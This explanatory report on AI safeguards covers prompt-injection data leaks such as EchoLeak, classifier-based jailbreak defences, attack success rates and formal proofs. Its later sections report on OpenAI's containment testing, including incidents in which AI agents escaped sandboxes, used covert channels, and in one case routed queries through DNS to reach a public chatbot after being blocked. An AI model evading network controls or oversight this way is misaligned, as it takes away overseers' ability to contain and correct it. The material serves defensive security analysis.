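In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a leak of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and files. They named it EchoLeak. An outsider only had to send an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal documents and follow the instructions in it. Its answer then included an external web address containing internal data, and displaying the answer sent the data to that address.

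The data left the company for the internet because the display program treated an address in Copilot's answer as safe to request. No access check inside the company failed, since the employee had the right to read the documents and Copilot searched them on her behalf.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes three defences that should have stopped the leak. A classifier looked for injected instructions, but it missed ones that read like a normal business request. An output filter removed outside links, but it recognised only some of the ways to write them, a common weakness of text-based rules. The browser allowed images only from listed domains, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft service that could fetch content from other sites, so it could forward the request. OpenAI's package service, Artifactory, failed in a similar way a year later.

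Microsoft fixed Copilot on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral say that Copilot now strips incoming outside content of embedded images and the kind of link that the filter had missed. Microsoft reportedly also added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations. Excluding messages is more dependable than stripping them because it doesn't require recognising an attack, but Copilot then can't use those messages in its answers.

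*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Both recorded that an attacker needed neither an account nor any action by the user.

Copilot had leaked data through displayed output before. In February 2024, a researcher reported that an email could make Copilot put inbox data into a link, though the data leaked only if the user clicked it. Microsoft fixed this in July 2024, but EchoLeak still worked six months later. In a July 2025 article on prompt injection, Microsoft (2025) says it responds to each report by blocking the general class of leak as well as the specific case. This is hard when the block depends on recognising every form of link, as EchoLeak shows.

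Sometimes a program other than the browser sends the data. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's research agent, where the service's own servers sent the request. A rule in the user's browser wouldn't have stopped it, and the company's monitoring might not have recorded it.

### Checking web requests instead of clicks

Agents that operate a browser need rules at another level, because they act by clicking, typing and scrolling. A click on the same spot might open an email on one page and delete it on another. Christodorescu and colleagues warn that rules about clicks break easily, but that there may be no concrete way to enforce rules written at too high a level.

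Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *ceLLMate*, blocked an agent from going directly to Hacker News, but it reached the site by searching for it and clicking on the result. They therefore built ceLLMate, a browser extension that checks the requests the browser sends to websites. However the agent clicks, it can place an order only if the browser sends the shop's server a request, which has a recognisable form.

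ceLLMate works as follows:

1. The website's owner publishes an "agent sitemap", which lists the security-relevant requests and what each one does.
2. The owner or another trusted party writes rules for these actions, such as "allow orders up to a set amount".
3. A model chooses the rules that fit the user's request. It sees only the request and the rules, so text on a web page can't influence it. The user confirms the choice.
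4. The extension checks each request against the chosen rules and blocks any that they don't allow.

A simple spending limit takes some care to enforce. Amazon shows the total on the checkout page but doesn't include it in the order request, so ceLLMate has to read the total from the page and make sure it is up to date. A limit of $50 per order would still allow two $49 orders, so ceLLMate can also count orders.

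In Meng and colleagues' speed test, 11 page visits on GitLab took 13.93 seconds without ceLLMate. ceLLMate increased that time by 7.25% with 100 sitemap entries, 10.1% with 200 and 15% with 300. Even the largest sitemap added less than 0.2 seconds per visit, which is short compared with a typical model call. The extension used about 25 MB of memory.

Meng and colleagues tested ceLLMate with scripts that acted like a completely hijacked agent pursuing 12 attacker goals on GitLab, and it blocked all 12. Every goal required an action that the rules forbade, so the test shows that ceLLMate enforces its rules but not how many real attacks it would stop. If the user allows the agent to post comments, ceLLMate doesn't check whether a comment contains a password. It also doesn't cover WebSockets, which many sites use for live updates.

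Choosing the rules is less reliable than enforcing them. The three models tested chose the right rules for at least 94% of tasks in each category. On shopping tasks that also required a value, such as a spending limit, they got both right 81% to 97% of the time. The user is supposed to catch the remaining errors when asked to confirm, so this step has the same weakness as other approval prompts.

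The largest burden falls on website owners, who have to list every relevant action and update the list when the site changes. Meng and colleagues wrote a GitLab sitemap with 51 entries by hand and compare the work to documenting a programming interface. If an entry is missing or wrong, the site has only the protection it has today. An owner who forgets to check who is cancelling a gym booking might also forget to list cancellations in the sitemap.

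Meng and colleagues doubt that websites will soon offer agents purpose-built tools instead, because it took about two decades for most sites to adopt encrypted connections. The same doubt applies to agent sitemaps. But their design lets others write the rules, so a company could start with the few websites its employees' agents use most.

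## Filtering inputs and outputs with classifiers

Rules on web requests, such as ceLLMate's, can't detect that a permitted comment gives away a salary. Developers usually use classifiers to judge meaning. Anthropic has published detailed tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are meant to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These classifiers guard against malicious users rather than instructions hidden in a stranger's email, but building a filter for injected instructions or leaked salaries involves similar choices.

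### Training a classifier from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the first version. They began with a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics in ordinary language. It permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, and forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. The training then works like this:

1. A language model without safety training writes questions on the listed topics, along with harmful and harmless answers.
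2. Software multiplies these examples by translating and rewording them and by adding known tricks for getting past safeguards.
3. A language model invents further attacks.
4. The team adds harmless conversations collected from contractors, so that the classifier gets plenty of examples of what to let through.
5. Training adjusts another language model until its scores match the labels on the examples.

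If a new danger appears, the team can add it to the list and generate new examples. But like any policy, the list can contain mistakes, and the classifier will reproduce them. When an early version of the classifier blocked too much, one of the team's remedies was to lengthen the list of permitted topics.

### Where the classifier goes

An input classifier scores the user's message before the model answers. It can block a plainly harmful request, but it has no information about what the model will write.

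Chat programs display an answer while the model is still producing it, so an output classifier has to work before the answer is complete. Sharma and colleagues trained theirs to predict, after each token (a word or part of a word), whether the full answer will be harmful. If the classifier's score passes a threshold, the software stops the answer, but the user keeps the text already displayed.

An agent also needs a check on what its tools return. Anthropic advises developers to scan results from any tool that uses the network as strictly as they scan web pages. In Claude Code and Cowork, a proxy can send each result through a small, fast classifier before the model receives it. This adds delay and doesn't catch everything, but checking after the agent has acted on the text may be too late to stop a leak.

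### What the threshold trades

A classifier produces a score, and its developer sets the threshold above which the software blocks an input or output. A lower threshold catches more harmful exchanges but also blocks more harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for their input and output classifiers. They chose the pair that caught the most attacks while keeping false alarms on sets of harmless requests below fixed limits.

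Anthropic knowingly blocks some harmless and low-risk requests, which it calls a "safety margin". It made this margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models, accepting more false alarms to be more confident that the classifiers would catch harmful requests.

An average false-alarm rate can obscure a much higher rate for a few users. Sharma and colleagues found that false alarms increased more for questions about chemistry than for ordinary traffic. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that the rate at which Anthropic's safety classifiers triggered on a test called FrontierBench fell from 42% to 5% with Claude Opus 5. Someone who does that kind of work all day would still find a 5% rate annoying.

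### Two versions, two kinds of evidence

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype with a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. They invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal one works on most questions in a subject. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and each answer had to be at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

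Nobody managed all ten in an estimated 3,000 hours or more. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's chat site, so it was far too strict to sell.

An improved version increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. In automated tests on chemical weapons, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. But people hadn't spent thousands of hours attacking this version, so the best evidence of security came from a different system than the best evidence of usability. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants in a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak against the first generation.

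### Constitutional Classifiers++

The first generation of classifiers judged questions and answers separately. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that this left a gap, because an answer can look harmless alone but be harmful as a reply to a particular question. They addressed this with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the question. It needed about 50% more compute than the two separate classifiers, so they looked for a first check that used little compute and could clear most traffic without running the exchange classifier.

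They settled on a linear probe. As Claude processes each token, it produces a long list of internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here the a's are the activations, and training chooses the weights w and the constant b so that harmful exchanges score high. The software averages scores across neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't block a whole answer.

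Each training example has a single label for the whole exchange, but a harmful answer may begin harmlessly. Cunningham and colleagues therefore focused training on the tokens that the probe scores highest for harm. Otherwise, the probe would learn to give harmless beginnings higher scores.

The probe uses activations that Claude already computes, so it adds almost no computation. For one openly available model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

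If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier examines the exchange, and the final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. Combining them helps because they tend to make different mistakes. The system ran on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow test, which scores exchanges without acting on them. Out of every 10,000 exchanges, the probe sent about 550 to the classifier, and the system would have refused 5.

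For each design, testers looked for attacks that answered more than five of eight forbidden questions at half the detail of an unguarded model.

| Design | Such attacks found | Attempts | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
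| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the saving in compute. Anthropic says the final system uses roughly 1% of the compute needed to run the model. Anthropic also claims an 87% drop in refusals, from the 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. The drop is about a third when compared with the 0.073% in the table, and two of the intermediate designs had even lower refusal rates.

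The improvement in security is less certain than the table suggests. At the first design's rate, testers would expect 3.7 such attacks in 198,000 attempts, and they would have about a 12% chance of finding one or none by luck. The three newer designs together had 8 in 993,000 attempts, which is better evidence that judging the whole exchange helps. (The comparison isn't exact, because the questions, the payments and the guarded model also changed along the way.)

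Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. This is stronger evidence than the 2025 result because the same system also had a low refusal rate. But testers in the bounty programme hadn't found a universal jailbreak for the two-classifier design either, and experts outside the programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

These figures apply only when the classifier is running and the surrounding software acts on its decisions. In the first bug bounty, one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports a much larger lapse, in which a misapplied setting left the classifiers off for 11 months.

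### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier detects 95% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It catches 95 harmful exchanges and misses 5, but it also flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the exchanges it flags are harmful.

The result depends heavily on how rare harm is and on the false-alarm rate.

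| Case | Harmful exchanges caught | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 95 | 5 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| False-alarm rate of 0.05% | 95 | 5 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 exchanges is harmful | 9,500 | 500 | 9,990 | 49% |

The classifier in the original example would have to wrongly flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless exchanges, a hundred times fewer than it does, for half of its alarms to be real. Catching the five harmful exchanges it missed would hardly change the proportion of real alarms.

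Whether 10,000 false alarms matter depends on what each alarm triggers. If the software blocks the answer, 10,000 of 10 million exchanges end in an unnecessary refusal, which many companies would accept. If a person spends five minutes reviewing each alarm, the reviews take about 840 hours. Reporting users or closing their accounts after a single alarm would be indefensible, since more than 99% of them would have done nothing wrong.

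Anthropic has run a second kind of filter since June 2026 that only selects conversations for later review. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software prompts Claude after each answer for a short assessment of the conversation, including a type of harm and a priority for human review. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. On Fable 5, the filter flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

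At that rate, the service in the example would have about 100,000 false alarms, too many to read, so the priorities matter. The percentages also measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't measure how much harm both classifiers missed. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* confirms that this assessment doesn't block anything and that the real-time safeguards remain in place.

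An attacker can hide harmful work by splitting it into requests that each look innocent. In *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, Abdullahi describes a service that Anthropic opened to business customers on 23 November 2026. It looks for patterns across requests. Several alarms from one account are stronger evidence of misuse than one, but a chemist's harmless questions may also trigger the filter repeatedly.

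### When an attacker keeps trying

A false-alarm rate describes ordinary users, who aren't trying to set off the filter. A detection rate is harder to interpret because attackers can try again. Anthropic's prompt-injection figures for Claude Opus 4.7 were roughly 0.1% success on one attempt and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. If every attempt independently had a 0.1% chance, the chance of at least one success would be:

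1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

These figures don't rule out that adapting helped the attackers. The 0.1% is rounded, and a true rate of 0.06% would give 5.8% after 100 independent attempts. The average may also combine easy and hard targets. If 8% of the test scenarios had a 1.25% success rate per attempt and the rest had none, the average would be 0.1% for one attempt and 5.7% after 100. Learning from failure raises the success rate after 100 attempts, and scenarios that nobody can break keep it down, but the two averages can't show how large each effect was.

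The comparison shows that the single-attempt figure understates the risk from a persistent attacker, here by a factor of 50 or more. These tests measure the model's overall resistance rather than that of a separate filter, but the same reasoning applies to filters.

Figures for older and newer models make the pattern clearer. The technology news site The Decoder gives figures for Opus 4.5, and Schneier (2026) quotes figures for Opus 4.8 and 5 in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

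| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3.0% |

Rounding can't explain the gap for Opus 4.5, so its attempts were not independent. Opus 4.8 and 5 were given a newer test than Opus 4.7, so their higher single-attempt figures don't mean that they are weaker. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score on the old test. The new test has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks.

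On the new test, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests of the same model, about 0.05% of direct attacks through chat succeeded, as did 3.77% of attacks hidden in material that an agent reads. A success rate therefore means little without knowing the kind of attack and the number of attempts.

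The most encouraging recent result is for browser agents. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, such attacks could still have a success rate of about 2.3%. They probably weren't, since real attackers can study the product first. Tests adapted to a particular defence generally find far more failures than fixed test sets, and Christodorescu and colleagues warn that defences relying on a model to recognise malicious instructions can be brittle for this reason.

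### Whether a filter can be a reference monitor

Christodorescu and colleagues argue that a language model can't meet Anderson's standard for a reference monitor, even if it correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time. They contrast such a model with the processor feature that prevents a computer from running data as code. Software can rely on this feature because it works every time, and they ask readers to imagine building memory protection on a feature that works only with some probability.

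If a monitor had a 1% chance of missing each attempt, independent of the others, an attacker would have an even chance of getting through within 69 attempts. Real attackers can do better than random guessing. A language model accepts a huge variety of inputs, with no clear boundary between safe and unsafe ones, so attackers can use search programs to find inputs that look harmless but still cause a violation. Once they find one, it may keep working until someone fixes the classifier. Nobody can prove that no such input exists. Christodorescu and colleagues think it may be impossible to build provable defences on a component like this.

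A filter can prevent a lot of harm without being perfect. VentureBeat reports tests of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen, in which attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without additional safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. The safeguards made attacks less likely to succeed, though the remaining success rate would be terrible for a reference monitor.

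Partial protection helps more when the attacker has to succeed many times. Sharma and colleagues model a weapons project as a series of steps and, based on their most successful tester, assume a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each. The chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps of a ten-step project is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They call the model illustrative. They concentrated on universal jailbreaks because the model fails if the attacker has one, since success at one step then makes success at the next very likely.

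Fixed rules also can't capture some important distinctions. A list of permitted words can't separate a chemistry lesson from help with a chemical weapon, and file permissions can't distinguish a tactful email from one that reveals a colleague's illness. Structural defences such as CaMeL can restrict where data goes, but they don't detect whether a sentence is harmful.

The objection is right when getting past the classifier once is enough to do serious damage and a fixed rule could prevent it. Cloud credentials are a good example, since one upload gives them away and the agent rarely needs to send them anywhere. A classifier can add protection, but the design shouldn't depend on it.

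Defenders of filters are right that they help against accidents and against harm that takes many successful requests. An agent that deletes too much while tidying a folder isn't searching for inputs that the classifier misses. The classifier's miss rate in tests, such as the 17% for Claude Code's auto mode, is therefore a reasonable estimate of its miss rate in use, provided the tests resemble the real tasks.

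When text is harmful only because of its meaning, a classifier may be the only automatic control available. The developer can then promise only a low rate of harm. If even that is unacceptable, it is safer to leave out the capability or restrict it to people the developer has checked.

A designer can get much of a classifier's benefit by letting it add refusals but not override fixed limits. If the classifier's approval is enough to open a network connection or run a command outside the sandbox, the boundary is only as reliable as the classifier.

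For the office worker's agent, a fixed rule could restrict replies to people she already writes to, and a classifier could hold back replies that seem to contain salaries or medical details. If she sends 20 replies a day and the classifier wrongly stops 0.1% of them, she would have a false alarm about every 50 days, which is rare enough for her to read each reply it holds back carefully. The classifier could still miss some wordings of a confidential detail, but the detail would reach only someone she already writes to.

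## Testing the safeguards and keeping them intact

Sandboxes and proxies, unlike classifiers, follow fixed rules, so engineers can sometimes prove that the code is correct. When they can't, they can test it by attacking it. A proof or test applies only to the system as it was at the time, and may no longer be valid after the system changes.

### A kernel with a proof

A formal proof is a mathematical argument that a program meets a precise description of what it should do. A computer checks every step. The best-known example in operating systems is the proof of seL4, a very small kernel. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) described how they specified the kernel's behaviour and proved that its C code does nothing the specification doesn't allow. If the proof's assumptions hold, seL4 has no memory errors that an attacker could use to take it over.

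The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, close to the size of the 10,000-line proxy in the earlier estimate of defects. The team spent about 2 person-years designing and writing it and about 20 on the proof, including 9 on tools and methods they could reuse. They expected the proof for a similar kernel to take about 6 person-years. Testing had caught only 16 of the 160 mistakes they found in the C code.

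Nobody could produce such a proof for the Linux kernel. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) puts the kernel at more than 40 million lines. At 6 person-years per 8,700 lines, a proof would take over 27,000 person-years, even if the effort grew only in proportion to the code. Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be small therefore also limits the work needed to verify it.

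Cloud companies can get around this by moving the code that separates customers into a small component and proving only that component correct. In December 2025, Amazon Web Services announced one, the Nitro Isolation Engine, for servers with its Graviton5 processor. Amazon says it used formal verification to show that the engine keeps customers' virtual machines apart.

The 2009 proof of the seL4 kernel assumed that the hardware, compiler, assembly code and start-up code worked correctly. Later proofs covered the compiled program on some processors and showed that the kernel can stop programs from reading or changing each other's data. They still assume that the hardware works correctly, and they don't rule out timing leaks, such as the processor-cache channel that OpenAI's agents used in a test.

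Proofs also depend on the system being configured correctly. A program on seL4 can use only the objects for which it holds a capability, a token that carries specific rights. If an engineer gives the office worker's chart script capabilities for both her spreadsheet and the network, the script can send the spreadsheet to a stranger without the kernel violating its specification. Similarly, a proof of Claude Cowork's egress filter would not have caught the mistake in its allowlist.

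### What a clean test record establishes

Most safeguards have no proof, so their developers rely on tests. Suppose the office worker's company tests n times whether her agent sends a confidential file to the wrong person, and it never does. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of this clean record is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The company can work out the failure rate p at which a clean record over n tests would be only 5% likely. At that rate, (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this 95% upper bound on the failure rate the rule of three.

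The agent sends 20 replies a day, or about 5,000 in a working year.

| Clean tests | Failure rate could still be | Failures a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 50 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 1 |

The bound holds only if the tests resemble real use. Tests with polite emails from colleagues give no evidence of how the agent will respond to a stranger who is trying to trick it, and who will choose his message deliberately rather than at random from the company's test set. The tests also have to differ from one another, since sending an allowlist the same request 300 times amounts to a single test.

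To test a fixed rule, it makes more sense to search for a request that gets through than to sample typical ones. Testers then need to check why each attack worked. When OpenAI had agents look for flaws in Linux, an early run produced 200 claimed takeovers of a machine. According to Help Net Security, human reviewers found that 20 of them had used a different, unknown flaw instead of the one assigned to the agent. Fixing only the assigned flaws would have left the others open to attack. OpenAI tightened its instructions and added an independent check that each exploit uses the assigned flaw.

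### OpenAI's tests of its own containment

In October 2026, OpenAI described a large search of this kind, in which its strongest models attacked copies of its own research infrastructure. Tom's Hardware reports that teams of agents tried to reach the live internet, cross an internal security boundary, and communicate between sandboxes that should have been separate. In some tests, an agent started with full control of its host machine, outside its sandbox and beyond the monitors, as if the inner protections had already failed. These tests checked whether the agent could still reach the internet.

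OpenAI gave the agents source code, configuration details and documents describing possible weaknesses, which is more than most outside attackers would have. The agents used hundreds of billions of tokens in total. They achieved all three goals in at least some tests, and some escaped from hardened virtual machines.

The communication results are weaker evidence of what agents would do unprompted, because in most of those tests OpenAI had pointed the agents to a channel or told them how to use it. Most of the channels were also slow. But the tests show that the channels exist, which is what the person designing the isolation needs to know.

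Some of the repairs were to open-source software that other companies also use. Diario TI lists a flaw in Kata Containers that let a program in a container take over the small virtual machine around it, though not the host, as far as anyone knows. It also lists a change to the system-call filter in Moby, the project on which Docker is built. The Kata advisory dates from February 2026, so some of this work began well before the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI also added monitoring checks for agents that try to coordinate.

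The agents found fewer flaws as the campaign went on. That could mean few were left, or that these agents had already found the ones they could. OpenAI seems to accept the second possibility, since it expects future models to find flaws that nobody knows about today.

*OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* quotes the company's view that it "must always be able to prevent" unauthorised access to the live internet. No test can confirm that it meets this standard. A failed attack shows only that one group of attackers didn't get out with the tools and time they had. Testing a copy of the environment also doesn't show whether the real one has the same settings.

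To decide whether training may go ahead, OpenAI now uses these tests in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company as calling them "an aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

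### What outsiders have checked

Outside evaluators have examined parts of OpenAI's systems, but not the repaired containment as a whole. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI for six days on behalf of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, covers what the agents did in July but not OpenAI's planned repairs. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

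A separate pilot review ran from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher, who could examine internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have hidden agents' actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the patches.

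The pilot covered the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive details from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it removed. The evaluators expect future reviews to be more open.

Neither review covered the offline environment or the October test results. Anyone can confirm from public records that the flaws in shared software existed and that the software's developers fixed them. As Diario TI notes, those records can't establish whether OpenAI's whole design works. Outsiders still depend mostly on the company's own account to judge that.

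### How the September escape happened

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had by 18 August added network controls that should have withstood any single compromise. A month later, a single wrong setting let a model reach the internet. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades made after July had proved insufficient.

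On 20 September, a model in training had to identify the author of a blog post. Its search tool returned nothing useful, and the network blocked its attempts to contact search engines directly. But the service that looks up domain names was forwarding queries outside the environment, and the model used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI had assumed that these queries stayed inside.

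The response worked only in part:

| Stage | What happened |
|---|---|
| Detection | Monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes |
| Human review | Someone began reviewing the alert three minutes later |
| Automatic stop | It failed, so the run continued |
| Manual stop | Staff cancelled the run about two and a half hours later |

The three-minute figure comes from Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, and Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) also reports the failed shutdown. Under the rules OpenAI published in August, staff have 30 minutes to show that a highest-priority alert is false, and should otherwise pause the activity. If this alert had that priority, they should have stopped the run roughly two hours sooner.

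OpenAI repaired the network by blocking such traffic at two independent layers and allowing lookups only for approved domains and record types. It also built a stop control that doesn't depend on each research job to shut itself down. ITHome, a Chinese technology site, reports that the control can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command. That doesn't include the time people take to decide whether to stop a model, which was probably most of the delay in September.

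An automatic stop and a block on outside name lookups both do nothing until something triggers them, so normal use won't reveal that either has broken. Somebody has to trigger both on purpose in the real environment, and again after every change.

### Late patches and new connections

A safeguard can also weaken without being changed, because people find flaws in the software it relies on. In its containment tests, OpenAI found that malicious compressed data could let an attacker run code through Brotli, a widely used compression library. The Indian Express' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that developers had corrected the mistake in Brotli's source code in February 2026, before anyone knew it was a vulnerability, but hadn't released a new version.

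Fixed versions came out on 21 October, about eight months later. Updates for Node.js, which includes Brotli, came out the same day. By the next day, researchers at the security company Imperva had demonstrated an attack on an unpatched version of Node.js. Versions 20 and earlier no longer receive support, so a company still running those versions would have had to upgrade or stay exposed.

The search for Linux flaws shows how large the backlog could become. In mid-October, OpenAI's agents produced exploits for 948 distinct flaws that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine, for $1,279 each. Ten days after the run began, the main Linux source code had fixes for 61 of them, about 6%. Help Net Security considers this fast work by the maintainers. Companies that use Linux must still wait for their supplier to release each fix, and then install it.

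Containers and process sandboxes rely on the host's kernel, so these flaws can weaken their isolation. Not all 948 are sandbox escapes, because the tests gave agents an ordinary user account on a desktop system, and a strict sandbox blocks some of the system calls needed to exploit them. Even so, The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (2026) quotes OpenAI as warning that, for now, anyone with a basic account on a system without the latest patches should be assumed to have full control of it if they have enough resources.

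The same article mentions that OpenAI had found just over 24 such exploits in June with an earlier model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. The two figures show that a test result can go out of date even if the sandbox stays the same, because the next attacker may be much better than the tester was. They don't measure how much the models improved, since the budgets and methods may have differed.

Patching is also becoming more work. According to Google's threat intelligence team, the number of vulnerabilities disclosed each month rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. That is about 350 a day, and a company has to work out which of them affect its systems.

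New connections are harder to notice because people add them to make the product more useful. Suppose the office worker's agent is allowed to send email only to people she already writes to, and she later connects it to her calendar. If the calendar service emails invitations to any address, the agent can now write to strangers. The email rule still works, and whoever approved the calendar may not know the rule exists. A company can catch this by listing what each new service can reach and repeating the relevant tests before turning the service on.

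### When layers fail together

If any one safeguard may fail, the obvious answer is to use several. Suppose an agent's harmful action has to get past a sandbox, a network barrier and a monitor, and each fails 1 time in 100. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a million:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

But suppose a single cause, such as a stolen administrator password, defeats all three at once with probability c. If q is the chance that a layer fails for some other reason, the chance that all three fail is:

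c + (1 − c) × q³

In the table, each layer alone still fails 1 time in 100.

| A shared cause defeats all three | All three fail |
|---|---|
| Never | 1 time in 1,000,000 |
| 1 time in 100,000 | About 1 time in 91,000 |
| 1 time in 1,000 | About 1 time in 1,000 |

The shared cause in the last row makes the system a thousand times less reliable, although testing each layer alone would give the same results as before. A fourth layer would hardly help if the same password could switch it off too.

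A claim that a system fails only once in a million attacks usually comes from multiplying the failure rates of its layers. This is valid only if the layers fail independently, so an assessor has to look for causes of failure that they share. Testing the whole system could reveal an error in that calculation, but by the rule of three, it would take three million trials without a failure to support the claim, and hardly anyone can run that many realistic attacks.

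| What the layers share | How it could defeat them together |
|---|---|
| A kernel | One flaw opens every container and process sandbox on the machine |
| A software library | Brotli is in both Node.js and the network proxy Envoy, so code on both sides of a boundary could have the same flaw |
| A service or credential | OpenAI's agents used Artifactory both to exchange messages and to reach the internet |
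| A physical machine | Separate virtual machines can leak data through the same processor cache |
| An administrator's account | One theft or mistake changes the settings of every layer |
| A model | Text that misleads the agent may also mislead a monitor built on the same model |
| A team on call | One misjudged alert delays every response that needs a person |
| A belief | If everyone thinks a test is offline, nobody checks the connection |

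OpenAI's technical report on the July incident calls for prevention, detection and mitigation controls that are independent of one another. Its later tests with an agent already in control of the host machine are a good way to check that independence, because they remove the inner layers and measure how well the remaining ones work alone.

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI concluded that "we should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models". It now monitors its most advanced models in most settings, including all internal use with tools. Monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. As models gain more access, the company relies more on their alignment (how dependably they behave as intended) and on other controls. During training it still relies heavily on sandboxes, because it can't yet count on alignment to prevent harm.

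*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports a similar view from researchers, who say better security controls alone won't prevent such incidents as agents become more capable. The September case supports this, since monitoring caught what the network let through. The automatic stop also failed when it was needed, which shows why adding layers isn't enough.

OpenAI replayed the July activity through its expanded monitoring, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face's systems. This is encouraging, but it is fairly weak evidence because OpenAI expanded the monitoring after studying that same incident, which makes the replay an easier test than a new kind of escape would be.

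OpenAI's conclusion matters less for the office worker, who would still gain more from giving the AI narrow permissions and a sandbox with no network access than from adding a second system to monitor it.

### What an assessor should ask for

An assessor who has to judge a product's safeguards should ask the company for:

- The written policy, with a list of every service the agent can reach and everything those services can reach in turn.
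- For any proof, the exact property and software version it covers, its assumptions, and who checks that they hold on this installation.
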